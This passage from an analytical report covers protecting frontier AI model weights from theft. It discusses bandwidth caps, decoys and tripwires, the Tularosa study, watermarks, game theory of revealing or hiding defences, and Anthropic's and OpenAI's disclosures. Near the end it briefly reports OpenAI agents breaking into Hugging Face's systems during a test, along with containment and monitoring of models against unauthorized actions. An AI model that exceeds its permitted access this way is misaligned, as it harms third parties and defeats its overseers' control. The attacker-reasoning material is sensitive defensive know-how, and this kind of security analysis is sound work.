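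Limiting outbound traffic caps how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes 23 days to copy, which gives the lab time to notice. RAND's version for SL4 builds the limit into hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it.

Some experts told RAND that limiting how much data can leave the servers was extremely useful and hardly affected normal work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. One difficulty is that the same servers may also have to send answers to customers. If the answers came to a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, they would need four megabytes a second. A lab that set the limit at twice that, to leave a margin, would give a thief enough spare capacity to copy out a two-terabyte file of model weights in about six days.

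Both measures still work against an attacker who knows about them. Security engineers try to design for that case, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Knowing about labs' security measures helps an attacker choose a target. If lab A's limit would turn a one-day job into a three-week one, and lab B seems to have no limit, he has a reason to try B instead, which is ordinary diversion. A lab can reveal less by publishing that a limit exists while hiding the exact figure and the traffic pattern that raises an alarm. RAND's SL4 list includes treating such details of the weight security system as sensitive.

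### Measures that outsiders can work out

RAND advises labs at SL3 to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying the system than its builders have. An attacker can do much of that study without breaking in. A company that advertises for engineers with experience of a particular security product has probably bought that product. Routine scans can also show whether a company's public websites are up to date. RAND cites a continuing survey in which automated scans find known weaknesses or other security issues on about 40% of websites.

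Staff give away more. RAND's report on algorithmic insights rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The report is about research methods, but an engineer could just as easily let slip a description of a lab's defences at a conference or social occasion, which no one could do with model weights.

Attackers can also learn about a lab's security from its suppliers. A firm that installs the lab's network equipment or guards its data centre knows a good deal about its security, and may protect that knowledge less carefully than the lab would. In a case RAND cites, the thieves who stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013 got in through a heating and refrigeration contractor.

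The same measure can therefore be visible to a state and hidden from a criminal gang. An intelligence service that works on one lab for months will probably learn about most of the measures in this group, while a gang looking for an easy target may never check. LoJack had less of this problem, because a thief could not tell from the street which cars had a tracker, however long he studied them.

Attackers can also infer wrongly. A lab with strong defences that advertises few security jobs may look weak, and an attacker who picks it for that reason will probably fail. His mistake helps the other labs slightly, just as a burglar who misjudges one house helps the other households in Shavell's model.

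### Decoys, tripwires and watching the staff

A decoy machine, or honeypot, looks like an ordinary computer on the network but does no real work. A tripwire credential is a fake password or key that a defender leaves where an intruder is likely to find it. No employee has a reason to use either, so almost any contact is a sign of trouble. RAND lists honeypots from SL3 upwards.

Decoys are an established but uncommon product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tested them with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The agency wants at least 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million tripwires such as fake passwords. It also warned that badly configured decoys can miss intruders, give the owner false confidence or even let attackers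 in.

The comparison with LoJack works better inside one lab than across several. A state may attack only three labs, but an intruder inside one of them has to look at many machines before he finds the weights. If 3% of the machines are decoys and he touches 50 at random, he has a 78% chance of touching at least one decoy, the same chance as the chop shop has of handling a car with a tracker when it handles 50 cars and 3% have them. Careful intruders touch fewer machines and do not choose at random, so the real figure would be lower. But a lab can make far more than 3% of its machines decoys.

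Decoys can also slow a thief down, and they are cheap to store. Suppose a lab keeps the real weights beside three fake files of the same size, and a thief who cannot tell them apart copies them one after another at one megabyte a second. On average he will have the real one after 58 days, instead of the 23 days it would take without decoys. These figures are calculated, not measured in a test.

Each decoy stays hidden until an intruder touches it, and the lab can then move it or make another. But an attacker who recruits someone who set up the decoys learns where they all are, so a lab has good reason to tell as few employees as possible.

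Staff monitoring is partly public by design. RAND wants employees at SL3 to know that the lab records their interactions with the weights. This may deter an employee who is thinking of stealing them, because he could lose his job and go to prison. It cannot lead him to steal from another lab instead, since he has access only to his own employer's weights, but a foreign intelligence service that approached him could try someone elsewhere.

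RAND's SL4 list also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, presumably staged offers from people pretending to be recruiters. These tests may be the closest thing at a lab to a hidden tracker. If staff know that a few such offers are tests but not which ones, they have a reason to report every one, and genuine recruiters are more likely to be reported each time they approach someone.

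### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on decoys comes from an experiment with professional testers, whom organisations hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, which separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the testers were warned about deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the testers got, using 123 of the 139 participants.

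Each tester spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers, in the role of a hacking group that had already broken in. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked almost exactly like real computers in a scan, but every attack on them failed. The instructions for one group with decoys and one without also included the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

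The researchers deliberately left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and counted how often the testers used it.

| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported (average) | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (average) | Testers who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
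| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

The decoys helped. Testers who faced them typed an average of 23 commands aimed at real machines, compared with 32 for testers who faced none, and sent 35% of their network traffic to decoys. They all set off a decoy alarm before they reported breaking into any real machine. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

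The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on any of the measures. Testers who were warned but faced no decoys reported fewer successes than the control group, and fewer of them took files (14% against 26%), but they used EternalBlue just as often. With only 28 people in the group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Some testers did blame decoys that did not exist, and one complained of spending most of the day on dead ends because of them.

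Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the simulated network was too tidy for a false warning to work, because a real network has faults and oddities that a suspicious intruder can mistake for traps. They cite earlier pilot tests on a working network, though those tests were small and had no control group.

When decoys were present, warning the testers about them did not weaken their effect and may have strengthened it. The warned group aimed EternalBlue at real machines less than a third as often as the group that had decoys but no warning. Half as many warned testers tried to log in to a decoy (11 against 22). The warned group also set off its first alarm sooner, after 12 minutes on average instead of 21. That could mean the warning made the decoys worse at delaying people. The researchers think it more likely that the testers went looking for the deception, and one tester admitted to wasting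 a lot of time on that.

Some of the results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that testers facing decoys took significantly fewer files, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). It also gives an average of 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups together, which cannot be right if their separate averages were 2.3 and 1.9. The researchers compared the groups on many measures, so a few of the significant differences may be due to chance, though nearly all of them point the same way. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues also found that deception, this time on the machine the intruder was using, stopped people from completing a data theft.

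A state's best hackers would probably do better than these testers, who rated their own skill at breaking into networks at 2.9 out of 5 on average. More than half of them said that a normal job lasted at least a week, and none faced a penalty for triggering a decoy. But the decoys were crude, and commercial ones can imitate a successful break-in.

The study measured how far an intruder gets, which corresponds to his chance of success in the three-lab example. It could not measure diversion, because the testers had only one network to attack and could not give up and try another. Real attackers' reactions may also vary. *Cyber expert feedback* (2023), which analyzed expert attackers' answers to questionnaires, found that they rarely expected deception, and that once they suspected it, some attacked more and others less.

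The results suggest that a lab loses little by disclosing that it uses decoys, as long as nobody learns which machines they are. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that publishing details such as the product and its location would make decoys less effective. In the NCSC's trials, 90% of organisations were more cautious and preferred not to advertise their decoys at all.

### Marks in the weights

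A lab can also hide a mark in the model itself. It can change many of the weights very slightly, in a pattern that only the lab knows and that does not noticeably affect the answers, or it can train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret question.

Suppose the pattern is a string of 40 ones and zeros, and the lab gives each of 1,000 copies a different string. The chance that an unrelated file matches one of the 1,000 strings is about one in a billion. If a marked file turns up, the lab can therefore show that the model came from the lab, which copy leaked, and who had access to that copy.

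A watermark in a model's weights does less than a tracker in a car. Police can follow a tracker and take the car back, but a watermark sends no signal, and nobody can recover stolen weights because the thief may have copied them. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer had leaked a watermarked version of one of the company's models. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it could not remove the file from other people's computers.

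The lab also has to see the stolen model before it can look for the mark. It would have that chance if a company sold the model to the public, but not if an intelligence service ran it on its own secret computers. Marks are therefore more likely to deter companies, customers and careless insiders than spies. RAND's summary lists of measures for the five security levels do not mention marks.

### What a state loses when a lab catches it

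LoJack deterred thieves largely because a tracked car could lead the police to their whole operation. A state caught attacking an AI lab loses less, and its losses are of three kinds.

The most direct loss for an attacker that gets caught is its tools. RAND explains that finding a flaw in widely used software is expensive but reusing it costs almost nothing, so states save such flaws for many operations. EternalBlue was a secret tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch that closed the flaw EternalBlue exploited on computers whose owners installed it, and the tool leaked a month later. Hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and by the time of the Tularosa study it was a standard test for professionals. A victim who captures a tool can cause the same loss by reporting it, though the NSA did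 not lose EternalBlue this way.

A rival can also obtain and use another group's hacking tool. RAND cites a 2021 investigation by the security firm Check Point, which concluded that the Chinese group APT31 had obtained and used a tool from the Equation Group, widely thought to be part of the NSA.

The size of this loss depends on how many other tools the state has. In 2019, the exploit broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones that needed no action by the owner. A state would lose more than the purchase price, because other operations may depend on the same flaw. But in the three-lab example, deterring a single attempt took a penalty of about $89 million, assuming the state incurred it every time it failed at the hardened lab. If only half of those failures exposed anything, the penalty would have to be about $178 million. RAND expects capable states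 to hold several unreported flaws at a time, so losing one would usually only delay them.

The second loss is people. In 2012 an American court sentenced Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer, to four years in prison after she tried to board a flight to China with company secrets. In 2023 American authorities arrested two Navy sailors whom they accused of passing military information to China for bribes. The agents bear most of this penalty. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to work for someone else, so an agent who confesses may not know which government to name. One recruit can also be useful for years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade before anyone caught her.

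Prosecutions and sanctions are the third, and they seem to do a state the least harm. The United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014 with hacking American companies, but they were in China and did not stand trial. In 2024 it imposed sanctions on a Chinese company that it described as a front for APT31. Cutting a firm like that off from American banks matters little if its only real customer is its own government. A company with a large foreign business, such as Huawei, which American prosecutors accused in 2020 of stealing trade secrets, has much more to lose.

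None of these losses looks large enough on its own to make a state stop targeting frontier models, although nobody outside an intelligence service knows how much it would sacrifice to avoid them. A lab that catches an intruder may still protect rival labs by telling them which tools he used.

In the three-lab example, secret hardening at A raised B's risk from 29.2% to 35.8% when the attacker went from lab to lab, because he failed at A and carried on with his tools intact. Suppose instead that every failure at A exposes a tool, A shares the details, and the attacker's chance at each remaining lab falls from 50% to 25%. B's risk is then 29.3%, almost the same as before A hardened, and the attacker's chance of getting a model from at least one lab falls from 77.5% to 64%. If exposure lowered his chances further, B would be safer than if A had never hardened.

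## When a defender gains by showing or hiding its strength

In the three-lab example, lab A gained slightly more from visible security than from hidden security, because the attacker then went to B or C. But an attacker can also learn from visible security where the valuables are, or which site is weak. Much of the work on whether to show or hide security comes from game theorists who studied terrorism after 2001, when governments had to decide which targets to guard and how much to say about it.

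### Why a defender might want the attacker to watch

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, conclude that a defender with several sites does better to make its protection public than to keep it secret. In their model, the attacker sees how well each site is protected and attacks once, at the site where its value to him multiplied by his chance of success is highest. The defender does not know exactly how much the attacker values each site.

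*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an earlier report on the same model, explains why publicity helps. A defender who acts in public can always choose the protection it would have chosen in secret, so it loses nothing and may find a better option.

Suppose a lab keeps its best model at site A and an older one at site B. The best model is worth $100 million to the attacker, and losing it would cost the lab $400 million. The older one is worth $50 million to the attacker, and losing it would cost the lab $100 million. An attack on an unprotected site succeeds 80% of the time. The lab can reduce these success rates by a total of 70 percentage points, split between the sites as it likes. For simplicity, assume the lab knows what each model is worth to the attacker.

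| | Success at A | Success at B | What the attacker does | Lab's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published protection | 29% | 61% | Attacks B | $61m |
| Secret protection | 30% | 60% | Attacks A one time in five, otherwise B | $72m |
| Published, plus free extra protection at B | 29% | 50% | Attacks A | $116m |

When the lab publishes its protection, the attacker expects $29 million from attacking A and $30.5 million from attacking B, so he attacks B, as the lab prefers. When the lab keeps its protection secret, he cannot rely on A being well guarded. If he always attacked B, the lab would quietly move protection there, and he would then do better at A. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, he therefore sometimes attacks A. Publishing saves the lab $11 million because it commits the lab to guarding A.

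The last row shows that a lab can protect a site too well. If someone gave the lab free protection for the older model, the attacker would turn to the better model, and the expected loss would nearly double. Bier points out that a defender may be better off discarding resources than spending them on a site that is already very secure.

Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009) reach a similar conclusion about computer systems in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*. They argue that well-protected targets can deter attackers by advertising their protection, since attackers who want money put their effort into weaker targets. In an earlier working paper, *Role of Signaling in Information Warfare*, Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2007) concluded that defenders are better off overall when they can signal. In the 2009 version, they say only that defenders may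 be better off, under some conditions.

Both papers compare targets that differ only in their protection. In Bier's model the targets can differ in value, but the attacker already knows how much each is worth to him. An attacker who doesn't know this may infer a target's value from its protection.

### Protection as a sign of valuables

Baumann and Friehe study thieves who can see a house's protection but not its contents. Owners with more to lose are more willing to pay for protection, so thieves are right to take an alarm as a sign of valuables. The alarm makes the house harder to rob but also more tempting.

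Suppose that houses with alarms hold $30,000 of valuables on average and houses without them hold $10,000. A thief takes 80% of what is in a house without an alarm and 40% of what is in a house with one. He expects $8,000 from the first and $12,000 from the second, so the alarm attracts him. If it cut his share to 20%, he would expect only $6,000 from the house with the alarm and would avoid it. Protection attracts thieves when

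average value with protection ÷ average value without it > share taken without protection ÷ share taken with it

In the first case the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. In the second the right side is 4.

An alarm can be worth buying even if it attracts thieves, because it reduces the average loss per break-in. Thieves in the model favor the more profitable houses until crowding makes houses with and without alarms equally profitable. Under one possible assumption about crowding, they enter houses with alarms 1.5 times as often as houses without them. If they enter a house without an alarm once in ten years, an owner with $30,000 of valuables loses an average of $2,400 a year without an alarm and $1,800 with one. An owner with $10,000 would save only $200 a year. At a price of $400 a year, only the richer owner buys an alarm, so it remains a reliable sign of valuables.

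When the number of thieves is fixed and attraction outweighs diversion, owners buy less visible protection than they would if they decided together. The usual result for a fixed number of thieves is that they buy more.

The evidence does not show which effect is larger. Baumann and Friehe cite American survey figures in which households earning $75,000 or more had 16.7 burglaries per thousand, compared with 32.8 for those earning $15,000 to $25,000. These figures do not rule out attraction, because thieves may try well-protected houses more often and still succeed less often. In the example, if the 80% and 40% were chances of success, thieves would succeed at 6% of the houses with alarms each year and 8% of the others.

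### Spending as a sign of weakness

A defender usually knows its weak points better than an attacker does. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyses the dilemma this creates. Extra spending on a weak site reduces the loss if someone attacks it, but may also make an attack more likely by revealing the weakness.

For example, a lab might hold equally valuable models at two sites. An attack succeeds 60% of the time at one and 40% at the other, and the attacker doesn't know which is which. The lab has ten units of money to spend on security. The table gives the attacker's chance of success in two cases. In the first, each unit spent at a site lowers the attack's success rate there by one percentage point. In the second, each unit lowers it by three points at the weak site and one at the other.

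| How the lab spends | Money works equally well at both sites | Money works better at the weak site |
|---|---|---|
| Five units on each site, visibly | 45% | 40% |
| More on the weak site, visibly | 50% | 38% |
| Everything on the weak site, secretly | 45% | 35% |

If the lab spends equally on both sites, the attacker learns nothing about which is weaker and picks one at random. If it visibly spends more on the weak site, he can tell which one that is. In one example, an attack on the weak site still has a 50% chance of success after the lab spends all ten units there, so he attacks it. In the other, eight units cut that chance to 36% and the remaining two cut the chance at the stronger site to 38%, so he prefers the stronger site even though he knows which one was weak.

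Game theorists call it pooling when a defender behaves the same way whether it is weak or strong. In the first case, pooling is stable because neither side gains by changing its behavior. The lab won't visibly shift money to the weak site, since this would reveal which site is weak. The attacker can only guess, because the lab would have spent the same amounts whichever site was weak. Powell finds that defenders generally pool when weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones. If weak sites are easier to improve, fixing them may be worth revealing which ones they are.

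An AI lab probably has some weaknesses it can fix quickly and others that take longer. It can repair out-of-date software with a single update, so it should do that at once, even if spies are watching. Rebuilding a tangled system of staff permissions may take many months, and a sudden burst of hiring for that work could show an intelligence service where to look. Steady improvement across the whole company would reveal much less.

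The table also shows that secret spending does at least as well as either visible option. But spending is hard to keep secret, because job advertisements and suppliers reveal a lot.

### Publishing the number but hiding the place

A defender can also publish some facts about its protection and hide others. Bier's case for publicity assumes that a defender can buy any amount of protection and that the first dollar does the most good. She contrasts this with air marshals, the armed guards on some American flights, because spending too little to hire one marshal gives no protection.

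Suppose there are ten flights and only three marshals. An attacker who can see which flights have a marshal will board one of the other seven. If he knows only that there are three marshals, he has a 30% chance of meeting one on any flight he picks. The government therefore gains by publishing the number of marshals and hiding which flights they are on. If every flight had a marshal, there would be no unguarded flights to hide, and Bier suggests that visibly armed marshals might then deter attackers better than hidden ones.

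A lab with one expert monitoring team and three computer clusters is in a similar position. It could tell attackers that the team watches one cluster at a time and switch clusters unpredictably, so that an intruder has a one in three chance of meeting the team whichever cluster he attacks. This works only if failure has serious enough consequences for him, as with the car thieves and LoJack.

Bier gives other exceptions to her conclusion. A defender that has spent its money on unimportant sites may prefer to hide this. Some hackers also take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, such as those of the US Department of Defense, so advertising strong security would attract them. An intelligence service presumably cares more about what it can steal than about prestige.

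### Defenders who imitate one another

The attacker may also not know whether the defender as a whole is strong or weak. Zhuang and colleagues worked through numerical examples of this in their repeated contest. The defender can tell the truth about its protection, say nothing, or lie. Telling the truth doesn't affect its payoff, but saying nothing reduces it by 1 and lying reduces it by 2. The target is worth 20 to the attacker, who starts out 90% sure that the defender is weak. In the first of two rounds, an attack on a weak defender succeeds a third of the time, for an expected value of about 6.7, while an attack on a strong one succeeds a fifth of the time, for an expected value of 4.

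What the defender says matters only when the attacker's choice depends on how strong he thinks the defender is. If an attack costs 2, he attacks no matter what the defender says, and if it costs 8, he never attacks. In both cases the defender has no reason to pay for silence. Bier similarly finds that protection itself is worth most when the cost of attacking is neither very low nor very high.

If an attack costs 6, the attacker would like to attack weak defenders and avoid strong ones. The strong defender stays silent to set itself apart, and the weak one imitates it a third of the time. An attacker who meets silence then thinks there is a 75% chance that the defender is weak, so an attack is worth

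0.75 × 6.7 + 0.25 × 4 = 6

In Zhuang and colleagues' model, the attacker always attacks a truthful defender but attacks a silent one only 85% of the time. He is willing to hold back some of the time because his expected gain from attacking a silent defender exactly equals the cost of the attack.

Zhuang and colleagues find that if an attack costs the attacker 4, only the strong defender stays silent. The attacker attacks it in the first round, but then recognises it as strong and leaves it alone in the second. This result is doubtful, because a weak defender would apparently gain by staying silent too. It would give up 1 by doing so, but if the attacker took it for a strong defender, it would avoid an attack in which it would lose nearly 7 on average. Zhuang and colleagues seem to get their result because they recalculate the attacker's beliefs for every combination of the defenders' choices,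 so the attacker in effect notices as soon as the weak defender starts copying the strong one.

In some examples, one type of defender finds short-term measures such as patrols expensive, so it builds longer-lasting defences and falsely claims to be running patrols. The lie works for only one round if the attacker later sees what the defender did, but it can work for both rounds if he doesn't. A lab would find this hard to copy, because it could hardly lie to spies in public without also lying to its customers and regulators.

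These are calculated examples with two types of defender and two rounds. When an example had several possible outcomes, Zhuang and colleagues kept those with the highest combined payoff for both sides, which they concede may be unrealistic for enemies. The examples therefore show that secrecy can be worth its cost, but not how often it is. Zhuang and colleagues expect defenders to tell the truth when the attacker already knows the defender's type and honesty costs no more than secrecy.

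A defender can also signal its ability to retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that vague signals of this kind can sometimes deter an attacker, even when the defender cannot be sure who attacked. A private lab has little ability to retaliate, so these signals would have to come from its government.

### Strengthening security because a model has become dangerous

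A lab may promise to strengthen its security once its models gain a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. When it announces the upgrade, spies learn both that the lab is harder to rob and that it now has something better to steal. Baumann and Friehe's condition applies here, though nobody has tested it on labs.

Suppose a spy agency thinks a lab's model is worth $60 million and an attack would succeed half the time, so it expects to gain $30 million before costs. The lab then announces a security improvement, and the announcement also raises the agency's estimate of the model's value. If the new security cuts the chance of success to 30%, the lab becomes a more attractive target once the estimate passes $100 million. If it cuts the chance to 10%, the estimate would have to pass $300 million. A lab that announces a dangerous model together with a small improvement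 in security could therefore end up worse off than if it had improved its security quietly, and announcing the danger before the new security is in place would be worse still.

The announcement matters less if the agency already knows how good the model is. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. But a lab may have a working model for months before releasing it, or may decide not to release it because it is dangerous. In those cases, the stronger security could be the first sign to outsiders that the model exists.

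Staying quiet helps only if the agency does not notice the change by other means. A published rule that links stronger security to dangerous models makes secrecy harder, because any visible improvement then suggests that a model has reached the rule's danger threshold. Without such a rule, spies might attribute the same improvement to ordinary caution.

A lab could avoid much of this by pooling, which here means giving its ordinary models the same protection as its most valuable one. A burglar can learn something about a house from its alarm only because owners with little to steal don't buy one. A lab would also reveal much less about any particular model if it strengthened its security on a fixed timetable, or one generation of models earlier than it needed to. The drawbacks are that researchers would have to work under strict controls on models that don't need them, and that the security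 might not be ready early enough.

Bier mentions the cheaper trick of guarding things of little value to mislead the attacker. A lab could put an unimportant project behind its strictest controls, but an employee who knew about the trick could reveal it, as with decoy machines.

The best choice may therefore change once a model is released. Before release, a lab has some reason to strengthen its security without saying why. Afterward, the model's abilities are no longer much of a secret, and the lab has more to gain by showing how well it protects the weights.

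## What AI labs disclose about their security, and to whom

Labs publish some details of their security and withhold the rest. Most of what they publish is in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic names the attackers it does not expect to stop. Google DeepMind ties its security to what the rest of the industry does.

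### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The scale is Anthropic's own and differs from RAND's. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but adopted them as a precaution. It said that more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including two-person approval, limits on outbound traffic, stricter approval of changes to its systems, and a rule that staff computers run only approved software.

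Anthropic called the traffic limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. An attacker could learn from this that the limits existed and were not yet that low.

The ASL-3 controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. A footnote to the announcement, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers unless they used known methods. AI Lab Watch, which reviews the labs' safety policies, quotes the longer version from Anthropic's policy at the time, which excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees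 as well as criminal gangs, so Anthropic promised somewhat less protection against insiders under ASL-3 than SL3 calls for.

Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders that same month. Until then, it had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level was many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

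AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version, but this is a guess about motive. Its stronger objection is that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a lab that is vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders. Two-person approval would stop some of these attacks.

Anthropic had also published a list of planned controls in October 2024, which is still on its policy page. Anthropic (2026) says it weighed transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. The list includes decoys, such as fake model weights, and searches of its offices for listening devices. Employees who need the weights would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic does not identify the fake files on the list, so, judging by the Tularosa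 results, it probably lost little by mentioning the decoys.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic's goal for the next level, ASL-4, which was to protect the weights from theft by states, with details to come later. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the security parts of the July 2026 version.

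| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND SL4 |
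| Automate AI research | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says that it cannot commit on its own to the recommendations in the right-hand column. It argues that if one lab paused to build defences while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. The recommendations also count rival developers among the possible thieves of model weights, and would exempt labs from defending against one another only if all of them were under a credible safety regime.

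Before the rewrite, AI Lab Watch had asked each lab to state what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short. The right-hand column does the first, though AI Lab Watch thought a model able to speed up research tenfold would call for SL5. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it will not keep, but worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

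The rewrite also requires a public roadmap of safety goals with dates. By July 2027 Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, but it does not publish the list. It had planned to finish the first phase of its long-term research projects by mid-May 2026, but postponed this to the end of September so that staff could work on the improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. RAND lists a completely isolated network for SL5, so readers of the roadmap in May 2026 could infer that Anthropic was unlikely to reach that level before 2027 or 2028.

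### Who sees the unredacted version

Anthropic redacts the public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and how it protects them. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to give a brief reason.

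| Reader | Roadmap | Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Redacted | Redacted |
| Staff with ordinary clearance | Complete, for all full-time staff | Nearly complete |
| At least 200 employees | Complete | Complete |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Complete | Complete |
| Outside reviewers, when there is a review | – | Complete, apart from what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body separate from the board. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It changed the policy because the company was growing and some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely.

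Two hundred people is still a lot to share a secret with. If each of them had a 2% chance of working for a spy in a given year, as in the earlier example of two-person approval, the chance that at least one did would be 98%. At half a percent each, it would still be 63%. The redactions therefore probably work much better against criminals than against an intelligence service that is willing to recruit staff. A thief who reads a Risk Report still has to get past the defences it describes, and the policy doesn't require the reports to include details such as alarm settings.

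Outside checks are limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their findings, including whether they agree with the redactions, but must not reveal the redacted information. Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not judge the results. The 2024 list of planned controls includes simulated attacks by outside testers, but no commitment to publish what they find.

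Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. A spy agency could learn from such an analysis that a valuable unreleased model exists.

### OpenAI's conditions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* classes dangerous abilities as High or Critical. For High models, it lists security practices such as strict access limits, several layers of defence, supplier checks, round-the-clock monitoring and simulated attacks. It cites general security standards, including ISO 27001, but specifies neither a RAND security level nor which attackers the practices should stop. Independent auditors are to validate the controls regularly, and OpenAI promises to publish summaries of their findings.

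AI Lab Watch found the list sensible but so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company was meeting it. It thought the practices sounded like SL2 or slightly better. It also said that OpenAI had ignored similar transparency promises in the past.

The framework requires additional security for Critical models during development but does not specify what that security would be. OpenAI expected to update the document before it had such a model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

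OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had an unusually dangerous model before all the work on it met the new standard. Pausing the non-compliant work reduced the risk, but the weights already existed. The company said it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists about a possible shift in what AI could do.

Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally classed the model as Critical, using the same definition as before, and the company released Astra two days later. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards at length and in detail, including the share of forbidden hacking requests that Astra refuses in tests (91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model) and how monitors stop the model from acting without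 permission.

In its account of Astra's risks, OpenAI says little about theft. It names two ways the model could cause severe harm, through misuse by a malicious customer or through unauthorized actions of its own. OpenAI's monitors and refusal training would do little to stop a thief who had the weights. The August statement had mentioned protection for the weights without explaining it. The omission may be deliberate, since details of the encryption scheme might help a thief and refusal rates would not. As a result, the public can judge Astra's safeguards much better than the security of its weights.

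OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives more detail about isolation. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and cuts the whole training cluster off from the internet. It regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The purpose is to contain the models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. Isolation should also make it harder for outsiders to copy weights from the training cluster, but it can't protect every copy, because staff and customers need to use finished models. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation during training than after release.

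### Promises that depend on other labs

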